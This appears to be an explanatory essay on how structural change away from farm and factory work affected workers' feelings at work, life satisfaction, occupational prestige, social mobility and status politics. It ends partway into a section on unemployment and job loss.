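Most people who left farms and factories gained less free time than forecasters expected, so how their lives changed depended a good deal on how their new jobs felt. Wellbeing surveys began too late to cover most of the move off farms, so the most thorough estimate applies recent survey answers to the jobs people held in the past.

### The mix of occupations since 1950

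In *The Changing (Dis-)Utility of Work*, Kaplan and Schulhofer-Wohl (2018) estimated how Americans' feelings at work would have changed since 1950 if only the mix of occupations had changed. Economists call the unpleasantness of an hour of work its disutility, and standard models assume that it is the same in every job.

Their data come from the American Time Use Survey, in which people account for every minute of a day. In 2010, 2012 and 2013 interviewers also picked three activities at random from each person's day, leaving out sleep and grooming. For each one, they asked how happy, sad, stressed and tired the person had felt, how much pain they had felt, and how meaningful the activity was. Answers ran from 0 (not at all) to 6 (very much).

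Kaplan and Schulhofer-Wohl took the answers about time spent on the main job and averaged them within 12 broad occupation groups, adjusting for age, race and education. They then combined these scores with each census since 1950:

average feeling in a year = sum over the 12 groups of (group's share of workers × group's score)

Suppose men in farming rate the meaning of their work at 5.0 and other men rate theirs at 4.3. If farming falls from 12 percent of men's jobs to 2 percent, the average falls by 0.10 × 0.7, or 0.07 points.

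The results differ sharply between women and men. The last column gives the range in which the average for all workers stayed from 1950 to 2015.

| Feeling at work | All workers | Women | Men | Band, on the 0 to 6 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | Fell | Fell | Fell | 0.85 to 1.05 |
| Tiredness | Fell | Fell | Fell | 2.35 to 2.55 |
| Stress | Rose | Little change | Rose | 2.25 to 2.45 |
| Happiness | Fell, then rose | Rose | Fell | 3.80 to 4.00 |
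| Meaning | Fell, then rose | Rose | Fell | 4.30 to 4.50 |

These changes are small. No feeling changed by more than about 0.2 points in 65 years, and the averages for women's and men's sense of meaning both stayed between 4.25 and 4.50. One reason is that the method counts only movement between occupation groups. A miner who swung a pickaxe in 1950 gets the same score as one who operates heavy machinery today.

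Men and women moved into different jobs and rated the same jobs differently. Both left factory work in large numbers. Women who operate or assemble machines report less happiness and meaning than women in other jobs, so leaving this work raised the average for women. Men in these jobs report more happiness and meaning and less stress than other men, so leaving lowered the average for men. Men also left farming, which they rated very high for meaning, while many more took service jobs.

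Kaplan and Schulhofer-Wohl offer several explanations for the different ratings. Men and women in the same occupation group may do different tasks, or women may face harassment in a workplace that men find friendly. People may also report the feelings they think a man or a woman ought to have about a job.

Women with no more than a high-school diploma accounted for most of women's gains in happiness and meaning, while both fell among the women with the most schooling. Men's loss of meaning was clearest among the less educated. Men's stress rose overall but not within any education group, so the overall rise may come from differences between men with more and less schooling who do the same kind of job. Among workers with a high-school education or less, meaning rose for Black and white women and fell for Black and white men, while happiness rose for white women and fell for Black women.

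Stevenson argues that economic growth has moved people from jobs they did to earn a living into jobs that gave their lives purpose. The estimates for educated women give this little support, but many more women had degrees in 2015 than in 1950, so the makeup of the most educated group had changed considerably.

### Three assumptions

The method assumes that an occupation produces the same feelings now as it did in 1950. If assembly-line work has always been more tiring than selling in a shop, but by less today, the method gives the right direction but understates the change. But the ranking of occupations may also have changed. Kaplan and Schulhofer-Wohl note that the meaning of a job depends partly on how much family, neighbors and the public value it, and they know of no past data that could settle the question.

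This assumption is especially doubtful for farming. The American farm workforce of 1950 included sharecroppers and cotton pickers as well as owners. The men still farming in 2012 were the few who stayed when most others left, and they had far better machines. Their answers may be a poor guide to how a hired man felt about weeding cotton.

The method also assumes that pay does not affect the feelings people report. Employers may have to pay more for unpleasant work, and the extra money may make workers report more happiness than the tasks alone would. Differences between occupations would then look smaller than they are. Kaplan and Schulhofer-Wohl think this matters more for happiness than for pain or meaning.

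The remaining assumption is that the job causes the feelings workers report. Managers report a lot of stress, for example, but people who would feel stressed in any job may be more likely to become managers. Farmers may find their work meaningful because they tend to find most things meaningful, or because of their lives outside work.

### Farmers at work and at rest

Kaplan and Schulhofer-Wohl could test this last assumption because the interviewers had also asked the same people about other parts of their day. They recalculated each occupation's score from the difference between how each worker felt on the job and how that worker felt the rest of the time.

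Suppose a farmer rates the meaning of his work at 5.2 and of his other activities at 5.4, while a hospital orderly rates his work at 4.6 and his other activities at 4.0. The farmer's job is more meaningful on the original measure, but the orderly's is more meaningful on the new one because only the orderly finds work more meaningful than the rest of his day.

The two measures agreed closely for most feelings and for most of the occupations that grew or shrank a lot. Farming was an exception. Among men, farming, forestry and fishing were very high in meaning on the first measure and quite low on the second, while service work went from moderate to high. The movement of men out of farming and into services therefore lowered meaning on the first measure but raised it on the second. For women, factory work was among the least happy occupations on the first measure and among the happiest on the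 second, so leaving it appears to have reduced their happiness on the second measure. The two measures differ mostly for workers with less education, the group for whom the original results were strongest.

The second measure also has faults. If people's pride in their work lifts their mood at dinner, subtracting how they feel at dinner hides some of what the work gives them. This seems particularly likely for farmers, who often live where they work and work with their families. The measure can also make a bad job look even worse, since people with bad jobs may be especially glad to get home.

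The decline in pain and tiredness is the firmest result. It is what anyone would expect as work moved from fields and assembly lines to offices, and improvements within occupations would add to it. The claim that men lost meaning when they left the land is much weaker, because a reasonable change in method reverses it. *The Changing (Dis-)Utility of Work*, a summary for general readers from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, nonetheless states that for many men "the more physical work of the past brought more fulfillment". It describes the findings as only suggestive but does not mention the check that reverses the result.

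Kaplan and Schulhofer-Wohl also suggest that Keynes's forecast may have been partly right. Keynes expected people to cut back on work because it was unpleasant. If much of today's work is enjoyable, people may do far less of the unpleasant work he had in mind, even though they spend many more than fifteen hours a week at a job. The idea is reasonable, but changes of a fifth of a point in either direction are too small to support much of it. Most of the improvement would have to come from within occupations, which their method leaves out.

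### Feelings over the whole day since 1985

Han and Kaiser (2024), in *Time use and happiness*, used feelings that Americans reported at different dates between 1985 and 2021, so they did not have to assume that feelings never change. They combined the happiness people reported during each activity with the time spent on it to calculate time-weighted happiness, which covers the whole day and not only work.

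This average can rise even if no activity becomes more pleasant. Someone who is awake for 16 hours and moves two of them from a task rated 4 to one rated 6 raises the day's average by 2 × 2 ÷ 16, or 0.25. It was unclear in advance whether Americans had made shifts like this. Krueger (2007) pointed out in *Are We Having More Fun Yet?* that women of working age spent less time cooking and cleaning in 2005 than in 1965, but also less time reading and entertaining friends, and more time watching television.

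For most of the period, women's time-weighted happiness improved significantly relative to men's. In the working-paper version, Han and Kaiser (2021) attribute this mainly to changes in how women and men spent their time, rather than to any activity becoming more enjoyable for one sex than the other. About half of women's gains since the 1980s had disappeared by 2021, during the pandemic.

However, people were happier doing domestic work and caring for others than they had been 35 years earlier, in 1985, and less happy watching television. How people felt while farming or typing could also have changed over 65 years, which is another reason to doubt the scores for 1950.

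The improvement for women seems to contradict the decline in their reported happiness. In *The Paradox of Declining Female Happiness*, Stevenson and Wolfers found this decline in several surveys and across industrialized countries. In the 1970s women typically reported being happier than men, but that advantage later disappeared.

Both findings can be true because they concern different things. Most earlier research used life satisfaction, which Han and Kaiser found only weakly correlated with their measure. Employment and higher income go with higher life satisfaction but have almost no connection with time-weighted happiness. A woman's days could therefore become more pleasant while she became less satisfied with her life, perhaps because she expected more of it.

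Han and Kaiser's measure covers happiness but not meaning. It begins in 1985, when farming had already shrunk to a few percent of American jobs, so it is better evidence about the decades when clerical work declined than about the move out of farming.

### Which jobs people find meaningful

Direct questions about whether a job is useful are also fairly recent. *Socially Useless Jobs* (2019), by Robert Dur and Max van Lent, uses surveys of about 100,000 workers in 47 countries at four dates beginning in 1989. About 8 percent considered their job useless to society, and another 17 percent were unsure. The shares varied widely between occupations but showed no trend over time. Three-quarters of workers therefore thought their work was useful, though most of them had jobs that a farmer of 1900 might not have recognized as work. This supports Altman's point that an outsider can misjudge how a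 job feels. But customers or employers were paying for what these workers did, so the surveys cannot show whether people would find meaning in work that nobody needed.

Economists have only recently begun to study meaningful work. Hendriks and Cnossen (2026), in *The Economics of Meaningful Work*, searched leading economics journals and found only 43 relevant articles. In the European Working Conditions Survey, workers' autonomy, sense of competence and relations with other people account for about 60 percent of the differences in how meaningful they find their work, while pay and benefits matter little. An occupation's title is therefore only a rough guide to how meaningful the work is, since a hired picker has almost none of the autonomy that the owner of the same farm has.

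People do not seem willing to give up much pay for meaningful work. In an experiment reported in *Work meaning and fair wages* (2025), economists offered representative samples of Dutch and German people hypothetical jobs that differed in how much they benefited others. Only a minority would accept lower pay for a job that did more good. On average, people would give up some pay for such a job, but much less than for flexible hours. Those who cared most about fairness were the least willing, which suggests that some of them thought useful work should not pay less. So someone could have gladly left a farm for better wages and still have lost some meaning by it.

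### Income and life satisfaction

Studies of feelings at work leave out the largest gain from structural change, which was higher income. Richer countries report much higher life satisfaction. In Gallup World Poll data for 2019 to 2021, Stevenson finds a correlation of roughly 0.8 between a country's average life satisfaction, on a ten-point scale, and the logarithm of its income per person. The relationship has the form

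life satisfaction = *a* + *b* × ln(income)

so each doubling of income goes with the same gain. Going from $5,000 to $10,000 adds as much as going from $40,000 to $80,000, which takes eight times as many dollars. Within each of the world's 25 largest countries, richer households are also more satisfied than poorer ones, and the slope is similar from country to country.

On this curve, total satisfaction depends on how income is distributed. If someone with $200,000 a year gives $10,000 to someone with $20,000, the logarithm of the giver's income falls by 0.05 and the logarithm of the recipient's rises by 0.41. By this formula, the recipient gains about eight times as much satisfaction as the giver loses.

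Some economists had argued that money stops mattering to people's well-being once a country is rich enough. Stevenson and Wolfers split countries into a richer and a poorer half and found that the link between well-being and the logarithm of income was, if anything, somewhat stronger in the richer half. Stevenson adds that this does not rule out a limit at incomes nobody has yet reached.

Whether growth makes a country happier over time is more disputed. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin reported that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that the country had not become happier as it grew richer. One explanation is that people care about their income relative to their neighbors', as Keynes thought they might. If only relative income mattered, richer people would be happier than their neighbors, but richer countries would not be happier than poorer ones. Stevenson's finding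 that the link between income and happiness is about equally strong within and between countries is evidence against this explanation. Easterlin and his collaborators reply that comparing countries at one date cannot show what happens as a country grows, and that short booms and slumps should not count as evidence about long-run growth.

*Greater Happiness for a Greater Number* (Veenhoven, 2015) examined trends in happiness using 199 series of surveys from 67 nations between 1950 and 2010. Happiness rose in most nations, by an average of 0.012 points a year on a scale from 0 to 10, or one point every 83 years. Veenhoven infers that happiness must have risen by more than two points over the past two centuries, but this extends a recent trend back into a period with no surveys. Some of the series cover only ten years. The trend contradicts the idea that happiness has generally stood still,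 but it does not show that economic growth caused the rise.

The United States is the hardest country to reconcile with the view that growth brings happiness. Since the early 1990s, average income has risen, but the share of Americans who call themselves "very happy" has fallen and the share who are "not too happy" has grown. Stevenson thinks part of the reason is that high earners received most of the gains. She also points to isolation, as average time with friends fell from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 in 2020, mostly before the pandemic. Black Americans' happiness did rise, closing about two-thirds of the gap with white Americans, which she attributes to a decline in racism.

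The American record is compatible with the formula. At 2 percent annual growth, income per person takes 35 years to double, and changes in family life, friendship or inequality over that time could easily outweigh the gain from one doubling. In *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, Marinescu points out that the decline in women's life satisfaction affected both mothers with jobs and mothers at home. She suspects that, under new norms, women were expected to succeed at a career and a family at once. If so, the same income can bring more or less satisfaction depending on what people expect of themselves.

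### Purpose in poor and rich countries

In the 2007 Gallup World Poll, interviewers asked more than 140,000 people in 132 countries, "Do you feel your life has an important purpose or meaning?" Oishi and Diener (2014) found in *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life* that people in poor countries were more likely to say yes, although they were much less satisfied with their lives.

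Oishi and Diener attribute the gap largely to religion. People in poorer countries were more likely to say that religion was an important part of their daily life, and Stevenson reports that the negative link between income and meaning disappears after allowing for this. Religion still mattered after accounting for differences in education, family size and individualism. The Association for Psychological Science's *Residents of Poorer Nations Find Greater Meaning in Life* quotes Oishi and Diener's explanation that religion "connects daily experiences with the coherent whole".

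Kuppens and Pollet (2014), in *Mind the level*, reanalyzed the same survey with each person's own income included. People with higher incomes were slightly more likely to report meaning, even though people in richer countries were less likely to. The difference between countries therefore does not show that people lose their sense of purpose as they get richer.

Richer people can report more meaning in life than poorer people in the same country, even if rich countries report less than poor ones. Suppose that 92 percent of poorer people and 96 percent of richer people in a poor country say their life has meaning, compared with 84 and 88 percent in a rich country where everyone has more money than anyone in the poor one. Whatever lowers the figures in the rich country affects both groups, so it is more likely to be a feature of the society than a result of having a higher income.

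Religion fits that description. Kuppens and Pollet found that religious people tended to have a greater sense of meaning, as did people living in religious countries, whatever their own beliefs. They also criticize treating countries as independent pieces of evidence, since neighboring countries share much of their history. When they allowed for this in a different study of national differences, the estimated effect fell by about half and was no longer distinguishable from zero. They did not report the same test for meaning.

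*The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with different questions. It asked about 203,000 people in 22 countries whether the things they did were worthwhile and whether they understood their purpose in life. Reported meaning was lower in countries with higher income per person. Indonesia ranked highest on both questions and Japan lowest. VanderWeele and colleagues caution that this does not show that growth reduces meaning, and that people may interpret a ten-point scale differently in different languages. Japan's low scores probably do not come only from a habit of choosing middle numbers, because Japanese respondents also scored low on questions with only two possible answers.

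None of these surveys can isolate the effect of leaving farm work. Poor countries have more farmers, but they also have larger families and are more religious. The results for American men in farming raise the same problem, since the men had a high sense of meaning both at work and in the rest of their day. Oishi and Diener hoped to follow countries as they grew richer, which would at least show whether meaning falls as religion declines.

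Other measures related to purpose vary little with national income. Stevenson finds that people in rich and poor countries are about equally likely to have felt proud of something they did, done something interesting, or been bored the day before. In 2024 the Japanese government began asking people to rate their *ikigai*, the everyday Japanese word for what makes life worth living, from 0 to 10. Richer people reported somewhat more of it, but income mattered much less than it did for life satisfaction. People with high *ikigai* were much more likely to volunteer and take part in community activities. Volunteering may give people a purpose, or people with a purpose may be more inclined to volunteer, and a single survey cannot separate the two.

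## How the ranking of occupations changed

People who left a shrinking occupation could gain pay and comfort but lose standing, or the reverse. As farming and then clerical work declined, the public's ratings of job titles hardly changed, but the ranks that researchers calculate from workers' schooling changed a good deal.

### Prestige surveys since 1947

In 1947 the National Opinion Research Center asked about 2,900 Americans to judge the general standing of 90 occupations, from "excellent" to "poor". Researchers scored each answer from 100 down to 20 and averaged the scores for each occupation. The center repeated the survey in 1963 with a smaller sample. In *Occupational Prestige in the United States, 1925–63* (1964), Robert Hodge, Paul Siegel and Peter Rossi found a correlation of 0.99 between the two sets of scores, where 1 would mean they lined up perfectly.

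| Occupation | 1947 | 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Farm owner and operator | 76 | 74 |
| Bookkeeper | 68 | 70 |
| Machine operator in a factory | 60 | 63 |
| Clerk in a store | 58 | 56 |
| Farm hand | 50 | 48 |
| Sharecropper | 40 | 42 |

American farm employment fell sharply in these years, yet farm owners lost only two points. On the 1947 scores, a farm owner who became a machine operator dropped 16 points, while a farm hand who took the same job gained 10 and a sharecropper gained 20. In French's study, tractors displaced hired workers, so many of the people who left farming probably moved to jobs that the public respected more.

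The scores are for job titles, however, and the work behind a title can change. American farms were much larger in 1963 than in 1947, so people rating "farmer" in 1963 may have been picturing someone with a bigger farm.

The American sociologist Donald Treiman extended the comparison to other countries in *Occupational Prestige in Comparative Perspective* (1977). He collected 85 surveys from about 60 countries and found that the rankings of two countries typically had a correlation of about 0.8. Treiman reasoned that every complex society needs much the same tasks done, and that some of these tasks require more skill or give people more authority and more control over resources. Those advantages bring power and pay, which people everywhere respect. On this theory, an occupation should keep its prestige when it shrinks, because prestige depends on what the work involves rather than how many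 people do it.

Rankings by pay are similarly stable. Oesch, Lipps and colleagues (2025) rated each occupation by where its median earnings fall among all earnings in the country, so mechanics score 50 if the typical mechanic earns the national median. They used several decades of data from Germany, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Occupations' scores had correlations of about 0.90 over time and 0.80 between countries. But when they applied the scale to another European dataset, it explained only a quarter of the variation in individual earnings. A few occupations can also move a long way even when the correlation across all occupations is high, as clerks did when they lost their pay advantage over factory workers.

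Treiman's critics dispute both his ranking and the agreement behind it. *National Contexts and Cross-National Comparisons of Structures of Social Stratification* criticizes scales like his for imposing categories from outside and allowing little for national differences. It describes an alternative that ranks occupations within each country by who marries whom. If teachers often marry doctors and seldom marry dockworkers, the method places teachers closer to doctors than to dockworkers.

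A national average can also be stable when many people disagree with it. *Intersectional Group Agreement on the Occupational Order* (Lynn, Shi and Kiley, 2024) used American surveys from 1989 and 2012 in which people sorted job titles onto a nine-rung ladder. It scored agreement from 0, for random sorting, to 1, for identical answers. No group scored much above 0.5, so two members typically placed the same occupation about one and a half rungs apart. Highly educated white men and women agreed most, among themselves and with each other. Less advantaged groups agreed less and did not share an alternative ranking, so their differences largely canceled out in the average.

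This measure probably understates how much people agree on the order of jobs, because two people who rank four jobs identically count as disagreeing if one puts them on rungs 9 to 6 and the other on rungs 5 to 2. Still, the results suggest that the stable national ranking reflects the views of educated people more than everyone else's. Earlier work by Lynn and a coauthor found that educated people tended to apply a simple rule that good jobs require higher education. By that rule, a farmer without a diploma ranks low even if his neighbors think highly of him.

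### Cashiers, typists and the spread of schooling

Ranks based on schooling have changed more. Song and Xie (2025), in *Occupational Percentile Rank*, rank occupations for each birth cohort using the education of the people in them and the number of workers in every occupation. Xi Song told Penn Today that cashier was a high-status job in the 1850s because few occupations then consisted almost entirely of literate workers. Typists and elevator operators also lost standing after the early twentieth century. Song named only a few professions that had kept their standing, including jurists, architects and engineers.

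Even if cashiers' work became no simpler, literacy stopped setting them apart as other people learned to read, much as the high-school diploma stopped setting clerks apart.

An occupation's rank can also fall because a lower-ranked occupation shrinks. Suppose 60 percent of workers are farmers, 20 percent are factory workers and 20 percent are clerks, ranked from least to most schooling. Factory workers occupy the 60th to the 80th percentile, with the average at the 70th. If farmers shrink to 20 percent and factory workers grow to 50 percent, the average factory worker falls 25 points to the 45th percentile, even though his job and schooling have not changed.

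### How the rank of farmers changes measured mobility

Social mobility here means how far sons' occupations differ from their fathers'. Because farmers were once a large group, estimates of mobility depend heavily on where researchers rank them. The 100 fathers in the last example, each with one son, can illustrate this.

| Father's occupation | Son farms | Son works in a factory | Son is a clerk |
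|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer (60 fathers) | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Factory worker (20 fathers) | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| Clerk (20 fathers) | 0 | 5 | 15 |

If farmers rank below factory workers, 45 sons moved up and 5 moved down. If farmers rank between factory workers and clerks, 15 moved up and 35 moved down. The whole difference comes from the 30 farmers' sons who went to work in factories.

Ranking farmers in the middle instead of at the bottom also lowers the correlation between fathers' and sons' ranks, from 0.51 to 0.36, when each man is given the average percentile of his occupation in his own generation. Much of the drop occurs because 60 of the fathers then sit exactly at the 50th percentile, which doesn't help predict their sons' ranks.

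The choice of ranking affects how we judge the move off American farms. Song told Penn Today that sons who left to become blacksmiths, truck drivers or sales workers achieved a higher status than their parents. A ranking by schooling may support that, but the Americans surveyed in 1947 rated a farm owner well above a machine operator.

Song, Massey and colleagues used about five million linked records from 1850 to 2015 in *Long-term decline in intergenerational mobility in the United States since the 1850s* (2020). They found that the correlation between fathers' and sons' ranks rose from less than 0.17 to as much as 0.32. At 0.32, sons whose fathers rank ten percentiles higher rank about three percentiles higher on average. Most of the rise occurred among men born before 1900, and mobility was nearly stable after the researchers accounted for the high mobility of people from farm families.

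Penn Today's article instead dates the decline mainly to people born in the 1940s and later. For those cohorts, a different measure fell, the share of sons from nonfarm families who outranked their fathers.

### The dispute over farmers' sons

Ferrie (2005), in *The End of American Exceptionalism?*, followed more than 75,000 Americans through the censuses and concluded that the United States was much more mobile than Britain between 1850 and 1880 but lost much of that advantage in the twentieth century. Long and Ferrie (2013), in *Intergenerational Occupational Mobility in Great Britain and the United States since 1850*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing American men of 1880 with those of 1973.

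By the simplest measure, about 51 percent of men in 1880 were in a different occupational group from their fathers, compared with 57 percent in 1973. Long and Ferrie found more mobility in 1880 only after they adjusted for the different mix of occupations in the two periods, which changed the figures to 58 percent for 1880 and 44 percent for 1973.

*Intergenerational Occupational Mobility in Britain and the U.S. Since 1850* (Xie and Killewald, 2013) traced the reversal to farmers.

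| | 1860–1880 | 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers whose fathers farmed | 361 | 20 |
| Farmers whose fathers did not | 78 | 5 |
| Sons in other work whose fathers farmed | 280 | 131 |
| Sons in other work whose fathers did not | 281 | 844 |

Farmers' sons became far more likely to leave, with 44 percent in other work in the earlier period and 87 percent in 1973. But Long and Ferrie's method uses odds ratios, which compare the odds that a farmer's son farms with the odds for everyone else's sons:

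odds ratio = (361 × 281) ÷ (78 × 280) = 4.6 in 1860–1880

The same calculation gives a ratio of about 26 for 1973. A ratio of 1 would mean that family background made no difference, so on this measure it mattered more than five times as much as before.

The ratio rose because about 80 percent of farmers came from farm families in both periods, while the share of fathers who farmed fell from 64 to 15 percent. Farmers' sons commonly inherit the farm and learn to work its particular soil while growing up, so farming can fill nearly all its places with farmers' sons even as it shrinks. Xie and Killewald adjusted the data for both periods so that farmers' family backgrounds matched everyone else's, and the difference in mobility between the periods vanished. They concluded that mobility had not declined.

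They also questioned the data. Long and Ferrie could link only 22 percent of the boys they looked for, and knew a father's occupation only if the boy lived with him in the first census. Only 69 percent of boys aged 13 to 19 did, so the sample covers about 15 percent of the boys it is meant to represent.

But the change was not entirely a statistical artifact. In another comment on the paper, Hout and Guest (2013) found that American farms in 1880 were far more open to men from other backgrounds than American farms in 1973 or British farms in either century. The figures above support this finding, since about 22 percent of nonfarmers' sons became farmers in the earlier period and 0.6 percent did in 1973. Young men without family land had lost a realistic way to become their own boss, although by 1973 few may have wanted it. Hout and Guest otherwise found that the link between fathers' and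 sons' status was quite similar across the two countries and periods. In their reply, Long and Ferrie accepted that total mobility matters as well as relative mobility, but maintained that much of this reanalysis supported their original findings.

Ward (2023) doubts that the nineteenth century was so open. Most historical samples contain only white families, which leaves out the people with the fewest opportunities. A single census entry is also a poor measure of a father's position, because "farmer" could mean a large landowner or a tenant on forty acres. These errors make sons' positions look less like their fathers' than they were. After correcting for both problems, Ward concludes that opportunity is more equal today than in the past, mainly because opportunity "was never that equal".

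European evidence is just as divided. Clark (2023), in *The inheritance of social status*, used family records of 422,374 people with rare surnames in England and found no measurable change between 1600 and 2022 in how strongly families passed on their status. If so, English families kept much the same social ranking while nearly all of them left farming. *A long view of social mobility in Scotland* summarizes a different consensus, that mobility in Europe grew during the nineteenth century and more slowly in the twentieth. Clark's partly genetic explanation is contested, and his sample may not be typical of the population.

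### From idleness to busyness

The signs of high status changed more than the ranking of occupations did. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the American economist Thorstein Veblen argued that rich people proved their wealth by visibly abstaining from useful work. They cultivated manners, sports and dead languages, which take years to learn and bring in no money. A man who had to work could still display leisure through an idle wife and servants. Veblen expected displays of goods to overtake displays of leisure in cities, where strangers can see what people wear but not how they spend their time.

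Dora Costa found that the best-paid American workers of the 1890s worked shorter days than the worst-paid, and that by 1991 the best-paid worked the longest. The reversal was still under way in the 1980s. According to the economists Peter Kuhn and Fernando Lozano, the worst-paid fifth of American men were more likely than the best-paid fifth to work long weeks in 1983, but by 2002 the best-paid fifth were twice as likely to do so. The increase in long hours was largely confined to salaried men, who earn nothing extra for working longer but may be promoted for it.

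In a 2005 essay on busyness as a "badge of honor", the sociologist Jonathan Gershuny linked this reversal to the source of high incomes. Veblen's rich lived on land and capital, which earned money whether or not they worked. Most privileged people today live on their skills, and earn money from them only by working. On this account, being busy became a sign of status because high-status people were busy.

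Bellezza, Paharia and Keinan (2017), in *Conspicuous Consumption of Time*, tested whether people treat busyness as a sign of status. In a series of studies, participants judged the status of fictional people who were either overworked or had plenty of free time. Americans gave the busy person higher status because they assumed that person was competent, ambitious and in demand, and therefore scarce, like a luxury product.

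The effect does not hold everywhere. In one experiment, according to Columbia Business School, Bellezza asked Americans and Italians about a 35-year-old man who either worked long hours or led a leisurely life. The Americans gave the busy man higher status, while the Italians gave it to the man of leisure, as Veblen would have expected. The researchers think this is because people admire busyness more when they believe hard work lets anyone rise. Bellezza also suggests that social media made it easy to tell everyone how hard one works, though this is harder to test.

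The man of leisure in the studies could be an heir or out of work, since he is 35 and has a lot of free time. Italians may have pictured family money and Americans a man who could not find a job. If so, the difference between the countries comes partly from how people guess at wealth rather than from how much they admire work. The studies also measured snap judgments of strangers, which may differ from the respect people give to neighbors and colleagues. The American answers are consistent with actual working hours, since Government Executive (2017) reports that the wealthiest American men work more on average than poorer men.

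### Lost standing and the radical right

People can lose status without losing their jobs, and some political scientists think this has helped radical-right parties. These parties won more than 20 percent of the vote in the 2024 European Parliament election (Abou-Chadi 2025, *Threats to social status and support for far-right political parties*). Noam Gidron and Peter Hall argued in 2017 that men without a university degree placed themselves lower in society, relative to other people, than they had in the late 1980s, and that people who feel low in status are more likely to vote for the radical right.

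In *The Declining Middle*, Kurer (2020) studied semiskilled workers in shrinking routine occupations, such as clerks and machine operators. In a conference version, Kurer followed the same people over several years in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom to see how their votes changed as they stayed in routine work or left it.

People who stay in routine work may differ from people who leave it, so Kurer weighted them to make the two groups comparable. For example, if one in four young clerks stays, each stayer counts four times and each leaver counts one and a third times, so both weighted groups contain the same number of young clerks.

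Workers who stayed in routine jobs turned to conservative and right-wing populist parties. Support for these parties faded soon after workers left routine work, whether they moved to a better job or a worse one. Kurer inferred from who changed their vote and when that fear of social decline mattered more than actual hardship, but weighting can balance only the differences that the surveys recorded. Some workers who moved to worse jobs may also have stopped voting, which would lower support for every party without easing their resentment.

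People's ratings of their own social position conflict with the idea of a general fall in status. Oesch and Vigna (2022), in *A decline in the social status of the working class?*, used surveys from eight Western countries between 1987 and 2017 that asked people to place themselves on a social ladder. Unskilled workers placed themselves below the middle class in every country, but the gap was no wider in the 2010s than in the 1990s, and their own ratings did not fall. A second European survey gave the same result.

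Oesch and Vigna's results may conflict with Gidron and Hall's partly because the two studies group people differently. Gidron and Hall grouped men by education. Far fewer men lacked a degree in 2014 than in 1987, because more of the ambitious ones went to university. Men without a degree could therefore place themselves lower on average even if no individual felt any decline. Oesch and Vigna grouped people by occupational class, though the membership of the working class has also changed.

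Workers did fall behind the middle class materially. *The Myth of the Middle Class Squeeze* (Moawad and Oesch, 2024) found that the working class shrank while middle-class employment grew in six countries between 1980 and 2020. In France, Germany and the United States, working-class household incomes grew by less than half a percent a year after inflation, compared with 1 percent or more for the middle class. Over forty years, that is less than 22 percent compared with at least 49 percent. The working class lost the expectation of doing better than their parents, while the middle class kept it.

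A ladder survey could miss this kind of loss. Unskilled workers were near the bottom in 1990, so they had little room to fall, and people may judge their place by comparing themselves with others like them. The routine workers Kurer studied stood higher, in the lower middle class, and feared a drop that most had not yet experienced. His findings and those of Oesch and Vigna can therefore both be correct. But if workers' sense of their own rank did not change, it cannot by itself explain why the radical right grew. New parties may have given voters a way to act on an old grievance, and immigration and other issues clearly matter too.

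Kurer expected the effect to fade as routine workers retired or changed jobs. Until then, it is hard to address with policy. According to a London School of Economics blog post, far-right parties won over anxious routine workers while offering almost no concrete remedies, and more social security would probably not help people whose grievances are mainly about esteem.

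## Life without paid work

Most people in the historical cases, or their children, moved to other jobs, so their lives are weak evidence about having no job. People who live without paid work provide better evidence. An unemployed person usually has less money, did not choose to stop working, and lives among people who expect adults to have a job. Other groups without paid work share only some of these disadvantages, and comparing them helps to show which ones cause harm.

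| Group | Income compared with having a job | Chose to stop | Others expect them to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term unemployed people | Much lower | No | Yes |
| Retired people | Usually lower | Often | No |
| Full-time homemakers | Depends on a partner's pay | Sometimes | Varies |
| Lottery winners who quit | Depends on the prize | Yes | Yes |

### An unemployed village

The textile factory that supported Marienthal, an Austrian village of about 1,500 people, shut down in 1929. Researchers from Vienna studied the village from November 1931 to May 1932, according to the University of Graz's *The Marienthal Study*. By then three-quarters of the families depended on unemployment relief. It averaged 1.40 schillings a day for each adult man or the equivalent in women and children, enough to buy about two kilograms of cheap flour.

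*Marienthal* (Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, 1933) describes a village where people had more free time and did less with it. Loans from the workers' library fell by 49 percent between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging for them. Subscriptions to the Social Democrats' serious newspaper fell by 60 percent, while those to a lighter paper from the same party fell by only 27 percent, though it cost unemployed readers more than twice as much. The researchers handed out clothing, taught sewing and arranged medical consultations, which let them observe families without arriving as investigators.

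Jahoda and colleagues called the men's leisure a "tragic gift". Men could hardly account for their days, and one wrote on his time sheet, "In the meantime midday comes around." The researchers watched the main street from a hidden window and saw two-thirds of the men stop at least twice along 300 meters, compared with about one-sixth of the women. Among people who walked without stopping, men averaged about 2.3 miles an hour and women 2.7.

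Many of the women had worked in the same factory. They still had cooking, mending and children to fill the day, and the researchers considered them "merely unpaid, not really unemployed". Yet many wanted to go back to the factory, and not only for the wages. One 29-year-old said that "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive".

The effects of losing work and losing income are hard to separate in Marienthal because the villagers lost both together. *An unemployed village* (Lazarsfeld, 1932) sorted them by morale and compared their average monthly incomes. The 14 percent classed as unbroken had 34 schillings, the 47 percent classed as resigned had 30, and the 39 percent classed as broken had 23. Lazarsfeld expected morale to collapse as relief ran out. But despair could also cause poverty, since five of the 33 poorest families were that poor because the husband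 had left, become an alcoholic or turned to crime.

The relief rules made things worse because anyone who did any paid work could lose their relief. Officials withdrew it from a man who had earned a little by playing the mouth organ. Villagers reported one another for such offenses 9 times in 1928–29 and 28 times in 1930–31. Some of the apparent lack of initiative was therefore a sensible response to the rules, but the rules cannot explain why people stopped borrowing free books.

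### Job loss and early death

Losing a job can also shorten a person's life. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) studied Pennsylvania men who had worked for the same main employer from 1974 to 1979. It counted a man as displaced if he left between 1980 and 1986 and his firm's employment had fallen at least 30 percent below its peak. It compared displaced men's death records through 2006 with those of similar men who were not displaced.

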